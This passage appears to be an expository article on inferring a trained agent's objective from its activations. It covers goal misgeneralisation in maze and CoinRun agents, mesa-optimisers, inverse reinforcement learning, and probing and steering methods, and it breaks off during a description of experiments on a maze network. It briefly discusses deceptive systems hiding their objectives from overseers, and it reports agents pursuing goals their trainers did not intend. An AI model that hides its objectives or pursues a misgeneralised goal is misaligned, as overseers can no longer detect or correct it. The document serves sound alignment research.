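# Inferring an agent's objective from its internal planning representations

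## Objectives, goals, plans and values inside a trained agent

An agent's objective is what its choices serve to bring about. Researchers usually infer an artificial agent's objective from its behaviour, by asking which outcome would explain what it does. In more recent work, they instead examine its activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way from an input to an action.

A very simple agent shows why behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's objective. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top-right corner of every training maze, and the mouse learned to reach it. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still found its way through unfamiliar mazes, but it ignored the cheese and went to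 the top-right corner.

Getting to the cheese and getting to the top-right corner required the same moves in every training maze, so no amount of success in training could show which goal the agent had learned. Its later behaviour is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training.

### Policy, reward, value and objective

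The mouse's network is a policy, a rule that maps a situation s to a probability for each available action a. It is trained with reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the policy's behavior by assigning a number to each step or outcome (say, 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for everything else). The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, its internal parameters, so that the policy accumulates more reward.

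Because reward often arrives late, many training methods also learn a value function. V(s) is the total future reward to expect from situation s, and Q(s,a) is the total to expect after taking action a there. In symbols,

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over what might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

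A trained agent's goals, plans and values are distinct from its training objective. Reward acts on the agent only by changing its weights. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that after training, the system's output no longer depends on the criterion used to select it. In slides on what reward might correspond to in people, de Font Reaulx describes a tension between requiring reward to supply update signals and requiring it to be what the agent tries to achieve. Updating the mouse's network with the cheese reward did not by itself make that reward the mouse's goal.

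A learned value function can also disagree with the policy. Langosco and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs through a level from left to right. During training, a coin always stood next to a wall at the right-hand end. Their agent had an actor (the policy) and a critic (the learned value function). The critic gave much higher values to the end of the level than to anywhere else, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. They then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent that pursued what its critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Their agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. Inferring its objective from the critic's highest values would therefore have led to the wrong prediction of its behaviour.

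### Four things that might be inside

Philosophy of action offers a way to sort this out. In the belief-desire model, which *Active Inference* (2026) applies to AI systems, an agent acts intentionally when two things together cause its behaviour: what it takes to be the case, and what it wants to be the case. For a trained network it helps to cut finer and keep four things apart:

- A belief about where something is. Activations that track the cheese would be an example. The mouse could have them and still walk to the corner.
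- A plan to get there, such as activations that encode "up, up, right" before the mouse has moved. If the cheese happens to lie on the way to the corner, the same plan serves either destination.
- An estimate of success, a number that rises as things go well. It rises by some standard, and somebody still has to find out which.
- Whatever makes that outcome, rather than another, the one the agent pursues.

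Only the last of these is the objective, and the network may not store it as a readable variable. A thermostat has a set temperature, and a conventional chess program has an evaluation function that its programmers can read in the code. A network trained to turn pictures of mazes into moves may have only weights, with its preference for the corner spread across many of them.

The cheese's position changes from maze to maze, so a network that needs it must compute it each time, and the result appears in activations that vary with the input. But a standing preference, such as favouring the corner, can stay the same in every maze, so a method that matches activations against a changing quantity can't detect it.

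Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that agents contain goals that a detector could read. They argue that different systems, and even different parts of one system, can implement the same goal in radically different ways, so a detector has no common signature to learn. A goal may also lie partly outside the agent. For example, they imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow.

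Langosco and colleagues trained an agent much like that mouse. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way, it chose the gem 89% of the time. This partly supports Rajcic and Søgaard, since the agent's target was not the one its trainers would have named. But a researcher who had found a representation of "yellow" and none of "line" inside the network would have predicted the choice correctly. If the network doesn't represent part of the trainers' description, the agent may not care about that part.

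Rajcic and Søgaard also ran an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. The test is narrow because the networks sorted points into classes and never acted in an environment, and the classifier had to find a pattern common to hundreds of separately trained sets of weights. Tracking how one agent's activations change across situations is a different problem, and probably an easier one.

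The objection about granularity is harder to answer. Winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin are different goals, but they may never have required different shots, and one can refine any goal this way indefinitely. The workable response is to give up on a complete description of the agent's goal and compare specific candidate objectives that predict different choices in at least some situations.

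### Learned optimisers and objective detection

In one kind of network, the objective would be a distinct component. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it runs no search; its designer did the optimising. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, they call the network a mesa-optimiser and the objective it uses in its search the mesa-objective. They distinguish this from the behavioural objective, which is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour) would recover. Systems that are not optimisers also have behavioural objectives, though a bottle cap's is only the trivial one of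 behaving like a bottle cap.

Why would training produce a searcher? Their argument is a trade-off. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and training has P bits of optimisation to spend, where each bit halves the set of policies still in the running. Building a network that does x bits of searching every time it runs uses up f(x) of that budget. Training has to spread the remainder over all N situations, whereas the network's own search goes entirely into the situation at hand. Each situation therefore receives

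(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. As N grows, the first term shrinks and search becomes the better buy: it pays to add search until one more bit of it costs N bits of training. Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model, and they describe a pressure in the other direction. Where developers spend vastly more computation on training a network than on running it, as they did for many models in 2019, training can do most of the optimising itself and leave behind a collection of finely tuned heuristics. The corner-seeking mouse does not decide between these pictures, since goal misgeneralisation, as Langosco and colleagues note, can happen with no learned optimiser at all.

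Proposals for objective detection, which date from 2023, define an internal objective more loosely, as the criterion an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to pick actions that lead to its target outcome. The mechanism may be a search or a set of heuristics. The hope is that an overseer could read the criterion while the agent is still working towards the outcome, and intervene if that outcome is unacceptable. Behavioural tests cannot guarantee this, because two systems with different objectives may act alike on every input tested, and a capable deceptive system would have reason to hide the difference.

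One would recognise the criterion by three properties. It should carry information about the target, it should reflect the current situation when the environment is complex, and the action-selection mechanism should use it. The proponents concede that these properties are weak. A belief about where the cheese is has all three, so a detector built on them would find beliefs that matter to action and could not distinguish them from an objective.

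A more direct attempt to isolate an objective, in a small reinforcement-learning agent, failed. The experimenter trained the agent on one reward for long enough that it knew its environment well, then trained it further on a different reward. The change in weights between the two stages should then have mostly reflected the change of objective. To test this, the experimenter subtracted that change from the first-stage network, hoping the agent would avoid the second reward, and briefly retrained it on the first reward to restore its general competence. The agent did not avoid the second reward. The second stage of training had altered the policy and probably much else besides the objective, and subtracting a change in weights does not turn a preference into an aversion. Averaging the changes over many different second rewards might cancel some of that noise, but this was only suggested, not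 tried.

Objective detection and the theory of learned optimisers both assume that the agent contains an objective which causes the outcomes it refers to. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed as an account of human values, does not assume a single objective of this kind. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, describes values as influences on decisions that particular contexts activate and that reinforcement builds up event by event. *Shard Theory*, an overview, gives the example of a lollipop. Reaching for a bright red disc in the middle of the visual field brings the lollipop to the mouth, and the reward strengthens the computation, or shard, that produced the reaching, so that it fires again the next time a red disc is in view. If crying brings the lollipop within reach, reinforcement strengthens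 the shard for crying too, and the two shards become linked.

On this view, a mouse can have both a corner-seeking tendency and a cheese-seeking one, each with its own triggers, and the question of which is its real objective has no answer. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a mouse from the same family of experiments in similar terms. The disagreement can be partly tested. If one stored criterion guides every choice, editing it should redirect the agent everywhere, whereas if the agent has several tendencies, editing one should change its behavior only where that tendency was active.

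### Reading and editing activations

Researchers have four main tools for such tests, all of which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey.

A probe is a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from a network's activations. To look for the cheese, a researcher would run the mouse's network on several thousand mazes, record the activations at one layer, and fit a simple formula that converts them into a position. If the formula also locates the cheese in mazes it was not fitted to, the position is decodable from that layer. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) warns that the implications of such a result are less clear. The cheese is already visible in the network's input image, so the probe measures how easily its position can be extracted at that layer. An elaborate probe may even compute the position itself. Barez and colleagues recommend using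 simple probes and comparing them with probes on random representations, and they treat a success as a hypothesis about what the network uses.

Ablation tests that hypothesis by removal. The researcher deletes a component, or just the information a probe found, and sees whether behaviour changes. If the probe reads a property along a direction w in the space of activations h, the deletion is

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

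With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), removing the part of h along w leaves (0, 4). If the mouse can then no longer get to the cheese, the deleted information probably mattered, provided the deletion did not damage anything else. If the mouse carries on as before, we can conclude very little, because the network may hold a second copy of that information.

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input. For example, a researcher can run the network on a maze with the cheese on the left, but insert at chosen places the activations it produced when the cheese was on the right. If the mouse now turns right, those activations carried something that affects its choice. The results can depend on the direction of the swap. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), patching from a clean run into a corrupted one finds activations sufficient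 to restore a behaviour, while patching from a corrupted run into a clean one finds activations necessary to maintain it. If either of two copies of the same information is enough to guide the mouse, restoring one may bring the behaviour back, but corrupting one may not change it.

Steering adds a vector to the activations to change behaviour in a particular direction. A common method is to compute the average activations over examples of a behaviour and subtract the average over examples without it. The resulting vector v is then used to replace the activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. In language models, a vector built from requests that the model refuses and requests it complies with can make refusal more or less likely. Barez and colleagues count a consistent effect as evidence that the representation influences behaviour, but they caution that the added vector may act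 through several features at once or through unintended pathways. It can also be unclear whether the vector changed the agent's objective. If it sends the mouse left, it may have changed where the network represents the cheese, how strongly the cheese influences the network's choice, or only the probability of moving left.

That leaves four questions to put to any case in which someone reports having found an agent's goal:

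- What did the researchers read: a location, a plan, an estimate of success, or something that makes one outcome the target?
- Does the agent use it? A probe alone cannot say.
- Does it decide the action? An activation can shift the probabilities of several moves without changing which move comes out on top.
- Which candidate objectives does it tell apart? If activations that track the cheese turn out to govern the mouse's route, "the corner and nothing else" is in trouble, while "cheese" and "anything yellow" remain level until someone puts a yellow gem in the maze.

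## What behaviour reveals about an objective, and what internal access could add

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer tries to recover a reward function that explains an agent's policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the case where the observer knows how the environment works, knows what the agent does in every situation, and can assume that the agent always acts optimally. Even then, the reward function is not identifiable, meaning that more than one reward function fits the evidence.

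A corridor of four cells, A, B, C and G, shows why. The agent starts at A and can step forward or back (a step back from A leaves it at A), and the episode ends when it enters G. Suppose it always steps forward. The obvious explanation is a reward of 1 for entering G and 0 for everything else. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values of C, B and A are then 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

### Many rewards for one policy

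Ng and Russell's central theorem gives the exact condition that a reward function has to meet. If R lists the reward attached to each state, the observed policy π is optimal when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_a contains the probabilities of moving between states under action a, P_π contains those under the observed policy, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of each state. The inequalities require the agent's own move to lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other move would lead to. They are linear in R, so a whole region of reward functions usually satisfies them.

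R = 0 is always in that region. If every state has zero reward, all actions are equally good, so walking to G is as sensible as pacing between A and B. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that further experiments can't rule this out, because an agent with no preferences may happen to behave like an agent with some. Ng and Russell suggested choosing, from the rewards that fit, one under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, with a penalty for assigning reward to many states. That is a sensible way to break ties, but it adds no evidence about the agent.

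A less trivial ambiguity comes from potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied how a designer can add rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer picks a number Φ(s), the potential, for each state, with Φ = 0 where an episode ends, and replaces the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They proved that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, it is also the only kind of change that is sure to do so without further assumptions about the environment. In the corridor, potentials of 0, 0.5, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and G give these results:

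| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward for stepping forward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Original value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Shaped reward for stepping forward | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Shaped value | 0.81 | 0.4 | 0 |

Shaping doesn't change the policy because the potentials of later states cancel along any route. From a state s, shaping lowers the agent's return by Φ(s) whatever the agent does, so it lowers every action's Q at s by the same amount. At C, for example, stepping forward was worth 1 and stepping back 0.81. After shaping they are worth 0 and −0.19, so the gap is still 0.19.

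The two reward functions nevertheless describe different agents. One is rewarded for reaching G, while the other is rewarded for moving along the corridor and gets nothing for entering G. Watching the agent learn may not distinguish them either. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one without them whose initial Q-values come from the potentials. For a broad class of policies, the two learners behave indistinguishably.

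How ambiguous an agent's objective remains depends on what data the observer has. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses this ambiguity for many kinds of data, assuming an unlimited supply of each. An optimal policy leaves the reward most ambiguous. To construct a reward that fits the policy, one can assign values to the states almost at will, set the rewards so that the best action in each state yields exactly that state's value, and make every other action fall short by any amount.

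Agents that make mistakes reveal more about their objectives. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), so the more value a mistake loses, the less often the agent makes it, and β sets how sharply the probability falls. With β = 5, such an agent would step back from C about 28% of the time. An observer who knew β could use that figure to calculate the 0.19 gap in Q-values, which a perfect agent's behaviour would never reveal. But shaping doesn't change any of these gaps, so the observer still couldn't detect it.

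Random outcomes create another ambiguity. Suppose that pressing a button opens a red door half the time and a blue door the other half. A reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue has the same average as a reward of 0.5 for either, so both reward functions produce the same behaviour. The difference doesn't matter for predicting the agent in the same building. But if the button is replaced with one that always opens the red door, pressing it earns 1 under the first reward function and 0.5 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when an action's consequences change, a reward function that fitted the old environment perfectly can give that action any average reward in the new one. Their result requires rewards that can depend on where the agent ends up, as they do here.

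### Separating what an agent wants from how it plans

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the agent acts well, or at least knows how often it errs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes any biases and mistakes. The observer knows only the policy, π = p(R). Any reward function can then explain any policy π, because there is a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

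The corridor agent could therefore be any of the following:

- An agent that wants nothing, with a planner that steps forward regardless.
- An agent that likes stepping forward for its own sake and looks only one move ahead.
- An agent that dislikes stepping forward, with a planner that always picks the worst available move.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the three strange pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces both. Any pair that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to produce the policy. The three strange pairs contain little else, so they are among the shortest. Flipping the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program's length, so "wants G and is good at getting it" is about as simple as "wants to avoid G and is perfectly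 bad at it".

They also argue that the explanation a person would find reasonable is longer than the strange ones. This argument is qualitative and relies on human psychology. For instance, a reasonable account of a shopper would have to specify how strongly an irrelevant number affects what that shopper will pay for chocolate, and how strongly for wine. The argument is weaker for a maze agent, which has fewer quirks to describe, but the sign flip is just as short to describe for a maze agent as for a shopper.

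Observing the agent in new environments doesn't solve this, because a planner that acts against its reward in one maze can do the same in the next. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what counts as a plausible reward or a roughly rational planner, and that observation alone can't supply them. Defining an objective as what an agent's choices serve to bring about already makes one such assumption, because it rules out an agent that hates G but always walks there.

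A planner is a function that specifies what the agent would do under different reward functions, but behaviour reveals its output for only one of them. Internal access could help researchers learn about the others. If they can find and edit a representation of the goal, they can see what the same planner does with a different one. The edit would change the agent's behaviour if the planner uses its goal, but not if the planner ignores it. Researchers would still have to justify calling the edited part a goal, since a network's parts are unlabelled and more than one interpretation may fit.

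### Changing the environment

If the observer can assume that the agent plans well, watching it in varied environments removes much of the ambiguity about its objective. Langosco and colleagues varied the environment informally when they moved the cheese out of the corner. Amin and Singh treat the problem more systematically. They set aside differences that no experiment could reveal, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number or adding the same constant to all of them, and argue that better experiments can reduce the ambiguity that remains. Adding a constant is sure to leave the best behaviour unchanged only in a task that never ends. In the corridor, an extra reward of 1 for every step would make it worth staying out of G.

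Their example is a grid maze in which an agent takes the shortest path to a square x from everywhere. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever doing so adds no steps. Moving the walls helps distinguish the two explanations. In one of the altered mazes, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. This favours the second explanation and gives some idea of how much more the agent values x.

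If the experimenter can set the environment's dynamics freely, Amin and Singh prove that a small number of experiments is enough. The procedure has two stages:

1. Let the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, until only the most rewarding state and the least rewarding one are left.
2. Offer it each remaining state for certain, or a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjust the odds until the agent is about equally willing to take either, and those odds give the state's reward on a scale from worst to best.

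For d states and a precision of ε, the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε). Inferring the rewards is harder for an experimenter who can only build walls. Amin and Singh simulated this on 10 × 10 grids where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. They inferred the rewards from one maze at a time, trying 100 mazes with ten settings of the inference method for each. Even the best combination of maze and setting got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5.

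This is compatible with the earlier result that shaping never changes the best policy, although the two seem to conflict. Amin and Singh attach reward only to the state the agent arrives in, while shaped rewards usually also depend on the state it came from. In the corridor, for example, entering B gives a reward of 0.45 from A but −0.55 from C. Their method recovers the reward partly because they assume it doesn't depend on the previous state.

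Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, let rewards depend on the state and the action. Their agents maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random, which makes them choose every action sometimes. They show that a single policy leaves the value function completely open. For any function v one cares to choose, the policy π is optimal, with v as its value function, under the reward

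f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′),

where λ is the weight of the randomness bonus, T(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. The corridor has three cells to act in and two actions in each, so there are six rewards to find. The policy supplies one independent probability per cell, three in all. That leaves three unknowns, which are the values of A, B and C.

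A second agent with the same reward function can supply the missing information if its discount or environment is different enough. Cao and colleagues prove that the two policies together then determine the reward up to an added constant. In the corridor, the potentials cancelled only because the designer had used the agent's discount, 0.9, to build the shaping. At that discount, a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 5 steps back from C 28% of the time under either reward function. If the discount falls to 0.5 and the rewards stay the same, it steps back about 2% of the time under the original reward but about 15% under the shaped one.

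*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this approach to groups of two and three experts, and finds that one degree of freedom in the reward remains undetermined no matter how much of their behaviour is observed. Cao and colleagues also note that to determine the reward exactly, rather than up to a constant, an observer would have to see the agent's rewards or value function directly in at least one state.

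These theorems are harder to use on a trained network, because changing its discount generally means retraining it, and the retrained network may have a different objective. Assuming the wrong form of discounting is also risky. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that two reward functions can produce identical behaviour in an agent whose discount factor varies between steps, yet have different optimal policies for an agent whose discount factor is constant.

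In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) list the assumptions behind Amin and Singh's result: the agent sees everything, maximises its reward perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language model agents. They also warn that an agent may keep failing to reach a target because it lacks the ability, and that this looks much like not wanting to reach it.

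### When the observer doesn't know what the agent believes

An agent that walks to an empty corner may want to be in the corner, or it may want cheese and expect to find some there. To tell these apart, an observer needs to know how the agent thinks its world works.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer who sees only an agent's behaviour can predict what it will do in a new environment. They assume that a world model, an internal model of how the environment responds to actions, guides the agent's behaviour. They derive bounds on what the agent will do in the new environment, and no method that relies on behavioural data alone can improve on them. Arghal and colleagues interpret these bounds as a strict limit on inferring goals, which depends on the gap between the agent's world model and the real environment and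 on how much the new situation differs from the old ones.

Reading the agent's beliefs directly would narrow that gap. If a probe shows that the agent represents the cheese's true position, and an intervention shows that it uses this information to navigate, a mistaken belief about the cheese is unlikely to explain why it walked to the corner. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives some reason to expect that an agent has a world model to read. It proves that any agent that performs well enough across a wide enough range of tasks has one encoded in its policy. The proof covers only fully observable environments, and it doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan, so researchers would have to establish that separately.

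### Recovering rewards from an agent's values

Suppose a researcher could read the agent's values as well. If action a takes the agent from s to s′, then Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of s′. Rearranging gives the reward:

r = Q(s,a) − γV(s′).

In the corridor, the original values give rewards of 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0 for the step from A to B, 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 from B to C, and 1 − 0 = 1 from C to G. The shaped values give 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45, then 0.4 − 0 = 0.4, then 0. The two agents therefore have different rewards, although no one could tell them apart by watching them in this corridor. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a Q-function removes the shaping ambiguity and leaves only the ambiguity from chance. This result holds for the Q-function of any policy, so the agent doesn't have to be a good planner.

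However, the formula recovers the right rewards only if the discount is right. With the original values but an assumed discount of 1, the recovered rewards are 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09, then 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, then 1. The agent now appears to be penalised for walking, though its reward function contains no such penalty. Someone who inferred a penalty of about 0.1 for each step, and none for standing still, would wrongly predict that the agent would ignore a goal more than ten steps away. The agent would set out for a goal at any distance, because 0.9 multiplied by itself any number of times is still more than 0.

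Small errors in the readings have a similar effect. If a probe overestimates V(A) by 0.05 and underestimates V(B) by the same amount, the reward for stepping from A to B comes out as 0.095 instead of 0. An agent that wants only G would then seem to value that step for its own sake. The formula subtracts numbers that are often close together, so a probe that estimates values fairly accurately may still give inaccurate rewards.

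The agent may not have the necessary numbers, because to choose an action it needs to know only how much better one action is than another, not the total for each. These differences, Q(s,a) − V(s), are called advantages. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that knowing the advantages does not resolve the shaping ambiguity. In the corridor, the advantage of stepping back from C is −0.19 under both reward functions. A researcher who found advantages inside the network would learn how strongly the agent prefers each move, but still couldn't tell which of the two reward functions it has.

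Many trained agents have a critic, also called a value head, which the training algorithm fits to the training reward. If the fit is good, a reward computed from the critic's values will be roughly the training reward, which the developers already had. The policy may pursue something else, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the spot its critic rated highest. A chess network's evaluation can also conflict with the move it chooses. Values count as evidence of an objective only if changing them changes the agent's choices in the way the new values predict.

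### Reading a plan before the paths fork

Plans offer a different kind of evidence. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an agent in steps. It has a goal g, forms or updates a plan p, and takes an action a from the plan:

g ~ P(g)

pₜ ~ P(pₜ | sₜ, pₜ₋₁, g)

aₜ ~ P(aₜ | sₜ, pₜ)

To infer an agent's goal exactly from its movements alone, an observer would have to add up the probabilities of every plan that each goal might have produced. That is too much to compute, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues keep a sample of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a plan, and reweight them as the agent moves.

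Their agent searches for a limited time, carries out the partial plan it has found, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. Modelling the agent this way lets an observer learn from its failures. In one example, an agent seeking a blue gem uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, when it should have collected two other keys. It never gets the gem, but the method still identifies the gem as its goal because it assumes a planner that searches with limited effort. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer needs an assumption of this kind.

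Now suppose the corridor forks after C, with G on the left and a second goal, H, on the right. Someone who thinks the two equally likely watches the agent walk from A to C. An agent heading for G would step forward every time, and so would an agent heading for H. The probability of G therefore stays at

(1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 1 × ½) = ½

until the agent turns. If the network already encodes the turn while it is standing at A, a probe may be able to read it. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time whichever way the agent is going to turn, and it reads "left". The probability of G rises to

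(0.9 × ½) / (0.9 × ½ + 0.1 × ½) = 0.9

before the agent has moved.

In this model the goal affects an action only through the plan, so once an observer knows the whole plan, the action the agent takes from it adds no information about the goal. A real network might choose its next move by some other route and represent a plan that has no effect, so the probe's reading needs the same causal tests as any other. The plan may also be too short to reveal the goal. If an agent plans only two moves ahead, its plan at A is "forward, forward" whichever way it will eventually turn.

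Even a complete and accurate plan doesn't show why the agent wants to reach the place where it ends. "Forward, forward, forward, left" is the right plan for an agent that wants to be at G, for one that wants some cheese lying there, and for one that likes whatever is on the left. A researcher can distinguish some of these objectives by changing what is at G and reading the plan again. A plan may also end at an intermediate stop, as it often does for Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' agents, which have to fetch keys before they can reach a gem. If one of their partial plans ended at a key, a researcher who took the endpoint for the objective would wrongly conclude that the agent's goal was to get the key.

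## A maze agent that seeks cheese or a corner

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The networks differed in how far from the top-right corner the cheese could be during training. For network n, it was placed at random within the n × n squares nearest that corner, so network 1 always found it in the corner itself. Mini and colleagues looked inside network 5 for what sent the mouse to the cheese. To their knowledge, no one had pinpointed a goal representation in a trained policy network before.

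The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer scans an image for small patterns and produces grids, called channels, that each record how strongly one pattern is present at each place. The network receives the whole maze as a 64 × 64 colour image and has no memory of earlier steps. It trained on 100,000 random mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, and was tested on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere.

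### Telling a wrong goal from a lost mouse

A mouse that misses the cheese may be after something else, or it may simply be lost. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation so as to exclude the second case. They compare two explanations of a path τ. One is that an agent with some reward function R produced it, and the other is that a "device", a policy with no goal, produced it:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R), summed over reward functions R

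p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d), summed over devices d

Here η is the prior probability of each reward function or device. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

Langosco and colleagues computed both sums in a small grid world where each candidate reward function gives reward for reaching one particular square. One policy kept walking to where the goal had been in training, and its path was about eight million times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. Another policy had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. Its path was slightly more probable under the device explanation. The sums quickly become too big to compute in larger environments, so for the mazes they relied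 on watching where the mouse went.

Network 5 is a less clear-cut case than the mouse whose cheese never moved. Its cheese moved during training, so a mouse that simply went to the corner square and stopped would usually have missed it and been penalised. In Langosco and colleagues' tests, however, agents still used location as a proxy for the cheese until the region where it could appear during training was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it.

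A comment under Mini and colleagues' original 2023 post argues that if training simply selected goals that maximise reward, network 5 would always go for the cheese, and it doesn't. The comment concludes that the network learned several goals, not all of which would maximise the training reward on their own. That is a reasonable reading, but the training also fits a single, more complicated objective of going to the top-right region and getting the cheese there.

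### Predicting which way the mouse will go

Mini and colleagues first tried to predict the mouse's choices from the layout of the maze. These mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path between any two squares. The mouse has to choose at the square where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner separate, which they call the decision square. They ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and the cheese outside the training region.

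The mouse reached the cheese in most of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃)).

The three features are distances:

- d₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner.
- d₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese.
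- d₃ is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

All three weights were negative, so a greater distance of any kind made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese. On mazes held out from the fitting, the formula was right 82.4% of the time and made over a third fewer errors than the constant guess.

Neither simple objective predicts this pattern. At decision squares, the mouse would always turn towards the cheese if it sought only cheese, and never if it sought only the corner. If it chose at random, with a fixed 71% chance of picking the cheese, predictions based on the maze would be no more accurate than the constant guess. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that context affects which one it pursues.

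The distance between the cheese and the corner provides most of the predictive power. Without that feature, accuracy falls to 75.9%, while dropping either of the others lowers it by less than one percentage point. Mini and colleagues show this effect with two mazes. In one, the mouse takes a four-square detour from its route to the corner to get the cheese. In the other, the cheese is farther from the corner, and the mouse doesn't take a two-square detour to get it.

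Mini and colleagues' claim about straight-line distance is weaker. An efficient planner's choices would depend on the number of steps to the cheese, not on how close it looks on the screen, so they infer that seeing nearby cheese activates cheese-seeking. They repeated the regression on 13 of Langosco and colleagues' networks. The weights on the other two distances were negative in all 13, but the weight on straight-line distance was zero in three and positive in a fourth.

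Other explanations also fit the behaviour. The mouse might have one objective in which cheese is worth less the farther it lies from the corner. Or it might want cheese equally everywhere but detect it less reliably in places where it never appeared during training. Either would produce a negative weight on d₁. Distinguishing them requires knowing whether the network detects distant cheese at all.

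### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around a maze and found 11 channels in which a patch of positive activation moved with it. In channel 55, for example, the activations were positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere.

To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze, a form of activation patching that they call resampling. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's location, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behaviour, even though the walls are different. Activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved.

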